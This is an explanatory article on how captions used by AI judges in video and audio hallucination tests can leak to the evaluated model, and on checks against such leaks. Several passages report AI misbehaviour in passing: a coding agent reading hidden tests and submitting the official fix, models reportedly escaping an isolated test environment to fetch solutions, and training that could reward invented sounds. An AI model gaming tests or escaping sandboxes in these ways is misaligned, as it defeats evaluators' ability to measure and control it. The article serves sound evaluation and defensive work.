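A judge given silent frames can only infer the sound from the picture, much like a model that ignores its soundtrack. At least one training method tells its judge to infer sound this way. *OmniVideo-R1* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find the parts of a video relevant to a question and describe them. The judge, a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-235B, checks each description against the corresponding segment.

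The judge's prompt treats descriptions of sound as accurate if they are "contextually plausible given the visual scene". For example, "people talking" is valid if mouths move. The judge is instructed to penalise a description of sound only if it blatantly contradicts the picture. A second prompt, which checks whether the chosen segments support the answer, also accepts visual context in place of sound.

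Without the rule, a judge that can't hear the soundtrack would have to reject every true statement about sound. But the rule also allows the typical cross-modal hallucination. A judge following it would probably accept the helicopter noise, and might accept "a dog barks" if the video showed a dog asleep on the kitchen floor. Because the judge's scores are also training rewards, the model could learn to name whatever sounds the picture suggests. A judge that has neither the soundtrack nor a written account of it would be safer leaving such claims undecided.

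Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, describing this stage of training as vision-centric and saying it leaves the model unable to capture subtle but decisive sounds. They therefore added a second stage that gives the model a bonus when its answer from picture and sound together scores at least as well as its answers from either alone. The final model scored 82.8% on Daily-Omni, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos with sound, compared with 75.8% for the better of two Qwen3-Omni models. The training evidently didn't prevent it from using sound, but multiple-choice questions don't test whether it invents sounds in its own descriptions.

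A judge given the soundtrack instead of a caption may not make good use of it. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested this in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* by keeping the words of a recording fixed and varying the speaker's emotion, intonation or when the emotion changed, so that a judge relying on the words alone could not tell the versions apart. Gemini, GPT and open models were often less reliable in ordinary comparisons than their success at matching contrasting examples suggested. Miller and colleagues conclude that these judges need thorough testing before anyone uses them to evaluate spoken replies automatically.

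In *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026), a judge with only transcripts matched or beat a judge with audio on two benchmarks of spoken replies. The transcript judge had instructions to make its best guess when it lacked the information for a rating. The human labels in those benchmarks may depend mostly on the words in the replies, or the audio judge may have used the sound poorly. Recordings of the same words in different tones could help distinguish these explanations, because a judge with only the transcript would have to guess.

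## How is the caption kept from the model being tested?

If the evaluated model could read the judge's caption, it could copy the caption's claims, and the judge would find support for every one. In the kitchen example, the model would score highest by reporting a lime. Leaving the caption out of the model's prompt is the obvious safeguard, but the caption's content can still reach the model through the wording of a question, a file name, feedback from the judge or training data.

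### Separate calls and separate storage

A sound design calls the captioner, the evaluated model and the judge separately, each in a new conversation. A call is one request to a model, together with everything the model receives for that request. The program saves the caption where only the judge's part of the system can read it. It also saves the judge's verdict and reasons, but doesn't show them to the evaluated model during the test.

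The same model can fill two of these roles if the calls share no conversation. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 in several roles to audit 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. The model guessed from the answer options alone in a call that shared no context with its other roles. *CapMem* (2026), which tests how well a model can answer questions from its own captions of a video, also withholds the earlier conversation so that the model can't draw on frames it saw while captioning.

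### How much would a leaked caption help?

*Video-Index* gives a rough idea of how much a caption can reveal. A small model captioned 32 frames from each video without seeing the question, and Claude Opus 5 answered from those captions. On 23 of 78 benchmarks, it came within five points of the score that Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved with the video, and on nine it did better. Earlier attempts to answer these 78 benchmarks from the questions and options alone had failed, so the captions supplied useful information. But the scores come from two different models, and Claude may be better at this kind of question.

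In a hallucination test, a leaked caption could be worth more, because the judge treats that same text as the truth. The benefit isn't guaranteed, though. Goel and colleagues found that captions made a text model less accurate than having no description at all, and Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, found that even an accurate sentence about an image can lower a model's score. They used 499 images of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, and added a true or a false sentence:

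| Model | Accuracy with no text | With a true sentence | With a false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 17.8% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 44.1% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 29.3% | 52.3% |

Strangely, a false sentence helped two of the models. The prompts with a sentence also told the model to trust the image if the two conflicted, which may have made it attend more closely to the image. Many questions asked what is "usually" in such a scene, so a model that answered "leftovers" was arguably right. The table is therefore poor evidence of how captions affect answers to ordinary questions, but it suggests that a low score doesn't rule out a leak.

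### Questions that give away the answer

Questions written from the caption can easily reveal parts of it. "What is the woman in the green apron slicing?" mentions the apron, so the model can repeat that detail without looking at the video. Questions can also pass on the caption's mistakes. If the caption wrongly calls a fruit a lime and the question is "What does she do after slicing the lime?", the model will probably write "lime" too, and the judge will accept it.

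Multiple-choice questions have a related problem, since models can often answer them without the video. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the questions and options from three video benchmarks. On VideoMME, where random guessing would score 25%, GPT-4o scored 47.0% and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%. They describe 40–60% of the questions in these benchmarks as answerable from text alone, which is somewhat too high because it counts lucky guesses. If Gemini guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer from the text, it could answer about 44% of the VideoMME questions that way.

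The paper describes four ways a model can answer correctly without the video. Some questions contain a verbal clue, as when a cookie becomes "more colorful" after someone decorates it. Others need only general knowledge, such as that people use ropes to descend cliffs. Sometimes the wrong options are absurd, like pouring cooking oil onto the floor. A model may also imagine a likely scene, such as a cat grooming itself, that happens to match the video. None of these requires a leaked caption, so a good score without the video doesn't prove that one leaked.

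VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, but later models could answer many of the remaining questions without it, so teams should repeat this check with current models. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) reports that a model without the video scored a reassuring 23.8% on 1,017 four-option questions, where chance is 25%. However, that model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find clues that it missed.

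The problem may be growing. Song and colleagues nearly matched the full-video score without visual input on 19% of benchmarks released through 2024, and on 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. They suggest that language models, which now write many of the questions, may leave recognizable patterns in them, but they did not test this.

*GroundEval* (2026), a test for AI agents, withholds the correct answer from the language model that words each question. That model receives details such as the person involved, the date and the type of event. A program then rejects any question that contains the answer or restates the outcome. If the model's questions keep failing this check, the program uses a fixed template instead.

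For the kitchen clip, a writer given only "woman" and "food preparation" could ask, "What is she preparing?" A program could check that the question doesn't mention limes or aprons. Every question still reveals something, in this case that a woman is preparing food. It seems sensible for the judge to calculate the hallucination rate without claims that only repeat the question, since they could make a model look more reliable than it is.

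### Subtitles, file names and instructions

Subtitles are a legitimate input if the test is meant to include speech, but they leak information if it is meant to measure what a model sees, or if they contain the judge's description of the scene. A file name like "woman-slicing-lime.mp4" can also give away the main event. Teams can avoid this by using random file names and removing titles, descriptions and tags before the evaluated model receives the recording.

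Notes meant for the researchers can also end up in the prompt. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), which studied how agents recover from errors, found that a task description included the success criterion "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream". Agents in every condition therefore saw the answer, including those that were supposed to work it out from less information. This made the difference between the conditions look smaller than it was.

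### Feedback during the test

*Self-Reflective APIs* found a second leak in the error messages. Agents in the comparison group received messages meant to be less helpful, but these also contained the answer. The paper recommends running an automatic test before every evaluation to check both the task text and the replies for answers.

The caption is most likely to leak through the judge's reasons. If the judge writes, "The caption has a lime, not a lemon," and the program adds that comment to the conversation before the next question, the evaluated model then has part of the caption, including its mistake. Even a verdict of "wrong" with no reason given narrows the possible answers if the model can answer again.

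Answers to other questions can also help a model. When Song and colleagues gave their attackers questions and correct answers from elsewhere in the same benchmark, the attackers came within five points of the full-video score on five more benchmarks. A team studying how models respond to feedback can deliberately show the model the judge's comments, but it should report the answers from before and after the feedback separately.

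### Published captions and agents with tools

*Glasseek* (2026) evaluates agents that search the web. It distinguishes external leakage, when an agent finds the answers online, from internal leakage, when a model memorized them in training. Blocking websites prevents only external leakage.

Internal leakage is a particular risk when a judge uses captions from an existing dataset, as in AudioCapBench, because the model being tested may have been trained on the same recordings and captions. A team can write new captions and keep them private, but the model may still have learned an older description of a well-known clip. New recordings with private captions are the safest choice, as long as they remain unpublished.

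An agent that can open files may be able to find the caption without searching the web. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to fix a bug in a program and could read the files containing the correct fix and the hidden tests. The agent submitted the official fix after checking that its files matched, so the result didn't show that it could solve the problem. The paper recommends running hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent can't read. In a caption-based test, the captions and the judge's prompts should also be kept in a separate environment.

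Isolation of this kind is established practice for agents, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes it in a checklist for assessing benchmarks. Isolation can still fail. According to OpenAI (2026), models in a supposedly isolated test environment reached the internet in July 2026 and obtained the test's solutions from another company. A model that can only watch a clip and write an answer has far fewer ways to get the caption, so the simplest protection is to give it no tools that the test doesn't need.

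### Releasing hints on purpose

Researchers sometimes deliberately give the evaluated model part of the privileged context. Zhou and colleagues did this with mathematics problems that were too hard to tell models apart. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each worked solution into three hints that did not reveal the final answer. On a set of problems chosen because two Gemini models almost always failed them, accuracy rose from almost 0% with no hints to 80% with all three. One or two hints separated the models best, because the problems were too hard with none and too easy with all three.

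The hints also changed which model looked better. On olympiad problems, Zhou and colleagues compared each model's solutions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The table shows how often two of the models won:

| Model | No hints | One hint | Two hints | Three hints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 47.3% | 40.3% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.2% | 43.2% | 45.6% | 47.0% | 44.5% |

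GPT-4 Turbo led Claude by six points without hints and trailed it by eight with three hints. These differences don't show in the overall figures, which are almost equal. Claude was also the judge, which may have affected the win rates, since judges can favour their own answers.

Scores with hints measure how well a model uses help, so a team should report them separately. It should give the result for each number of hints, including zero, and publish the hints. It shouldn't rank a model that had hints against one that didn't.

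The same method could make video questions easier, for example by telling the model when to look or that the fruit is a citrus, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. With such hints, the judge would have to ignore any claim that only repeats a hint, and a hint based on a faulty caption would pass the caption's mistake on to the model.

### How training passes on a caption that the model never reads

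A caption can influence a model through rewards. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 system had ChatGPT score answers using GPT-4V's captions, sampled six answers to each of 20,000 questions. For each question, they chose one answer that scored at least 3 out of 5 and one that scored below 3, and left out questions where all six answers fell on the same side. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which minimizes this quantity:

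$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,V)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,V)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,V)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,V)}\right)\right]$$

Here $V$ is the video, $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed copy of the model from the start of training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the fixed copy. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely than they are under that copy.

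The caption doesn't appear in the formula, but the judge used it in choosing which answer was $y_w$ and which was $y_l$. If the caption calls a lemon a lime, "She slices a lime" will probably be the preferred answer, and training will make the model more likely to call the lemon a lime. One such mistake among 17,000 pairs would hardly matter, but if the captioner often confuses the two fruits, the model could learn to confuse them in new videos too.

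Before the preference training, Zhang and colleagues had also trained the model on captions directly. They trained it first to reproduce GPT-4V's captions for 900,000 videos, and then on 240,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written from such captions. The 20,000 questions came from those 240,000, so the model had already trained on their reference answers.

They also built a new test in which both the questions and the judge's evidence came from captions, and scored it with the same version of ChatGPT that had scored the training answers. A model could do well on this test by learning the habits of that captioner and judge. Human-checked captions and a different judge would better show whether the model had become more accurate.

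### What should the judge not know?

A judge might give answers higher scores if its prompt shows that they come from the new method or from a model with a good reputation. Researchers can prevent this by removing model names and experimental conditions from the prompt, much as Ahmed and colleagues did for their human annotators.

Lai and Huang measured how much this information mattered for their judge, GPT-4o-mini. It normally received the question, the correct answer, the model's answer, the added sentence, and a label for whether that sentence was true, false or irrelevant. They repeated the grading with a judge that received only the question and the two answers:

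| Sentence that the evaluated model received | Answers | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| True | 600 | 92.5% |
| False | 600 | 85.7% |
| Irrelevant | 599 | 92.5% |
| All | 1,799 | 90.2% |

The blind judge's scores were 0.8 points lower on average, and Lai and Huang see no evidence of materially inflated scores. This is reassuring about the overall average, but the judges disagreed on about one in seven answers in the false-text condition, which the paper's main results depend on. The paper doesn't report the average difference for that condition alone, and an increase there could have partly cancelled out a decrease elsewhere.

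The disagreements don't show that the original judge was wrong. One of the researchers reviewed 719 of its verdicts and accepted 718, which would mean the blind judge made most of the mistakes. But the reviewer saw each verdict before deciding and may have accepted some too readily.

Hiding the experimental condition from the judge is easier in a caption-based test because the judge rarely needs to know it. If the judge's instructions depend on which inputs the evaluated model had, such as sound, the judge should know what those inputs were. It doesn't need to know the model's name or which result the researchers expect.

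### Hiding which claims belong together

The evaluated model can also exploit the structure of a test. *OmniHalluc-L* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 pairs of claims about 638 long videos. One claim in each pair is true, and the other attaches the same real events to the wrong speaker, moment, scene or sound. For the kitchen clip, a pair might be "The kettle whistles before she turns her head" and "The kettle whistles after she turns her head."

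The model receives one claim at a time and answers yes or no. It isn't told which claims form a pair, that each pair has exactly one true claim, or where in the video the evidence is. It gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one, so random guessing scores 25% and always answering "yes" scores zero. If the model were shown both claims and told that one was true, guessing would score 50%, and it could often do better by picking the more plausible claim.

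Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.5%, and the best open model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 41.6%. Models that received only the pictures scored between 24.5% and 30.8%, so any clues in the wording and pictures helped them little. Dong and colleagues also had people check the claims for wording that gave away the answer.

### How can a team check for leaks?

No single check covers every route. Some of the checks below are established practice, while others are reasonable inferences from how leaks work:

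| Check | What it can reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the questions without the recording | Answers that a model can guess from the wording | Established for video benchmarks |
| Replace the recording with a blank video | Reliance on any text that comes with it | Established as a test of reliance on text; its use to find caption leaks is an inference |
| Search the prompts for answers | Leaks in questions, instructions and feedback | Used in text-based agent tests |
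| Review what an agent opened and read | Access to stored captions or online answers | Used in agent tests |
| Change the stored captions and run the model again | Access to the captions during the test | Inference |
| Search the answers for a caption's peculiar errors | Copying by any route, including training | Inference |

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) used blank videos to measure what models answer when the prompt is the only source of information. They asked about the order of steps in cooking videos but showed only black frames. The right response was that the video didn't contain the answer. People gave that response every time, GPT-5-nano gave it 56.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.3% of the time. The other four models scored between 14% and 18%.

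A model that has learned how people usually cook can produce a likely sequence of steps without any video, so these failures are not evidence of leaked captions. To find a leak, a team would have to look for correct details that the question doesn't suggest and that a model is unlikely to guess, such as the brand on a kettle.

The blank video should keep the original's file name, subtitles and other accompanying text, because these could be the source of the leak. *SuperMemory-VQA* withheld transcripts and metadata in its check, so its result covers only leaks through the questions and options. A blank-video test can also miss memorized captions, since a model may need to recognize the footage before it recalls the caption.

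For agents, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a judge read a record of the agent's actions and score any leak from 0 to 3. The judge also uses privileged context, since it is given the expected answer and the agent was not. Its instructions count an answer in the prompt as a possible violation even if the agent ignored it. They also cover cases where the exact question and solution seem to have appeared in the model's training data.

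A team could test the barrier more directly by changing the stored captions. It could swap "lime" for "melon" in the judge's copy and have the evaluated model answer again. If the barrier works, the answers should change no more than they would between two ordinary runs. This test wouldn't reveal a leak through training or through questions the team had already written.

Searching the model's answers for the caption's unusual errors could catch some of those leaks. If the caption wrongly describes a wooden spoon as a silver trumpet, an answer that also mentions a silver trumpet is suspicious. If the caption calls a lemon a lime, an answer that repeats the error is much weaker evidence, because another model could easily make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often share wrong answers, so the team should check whether the evaluated model repeats the caption's errors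 more often than similar models that could not have seen the caption. Even then, a high rate could mean only that the evaluated model and the captioner tend to make the same mistakes, especially if the same company made both.
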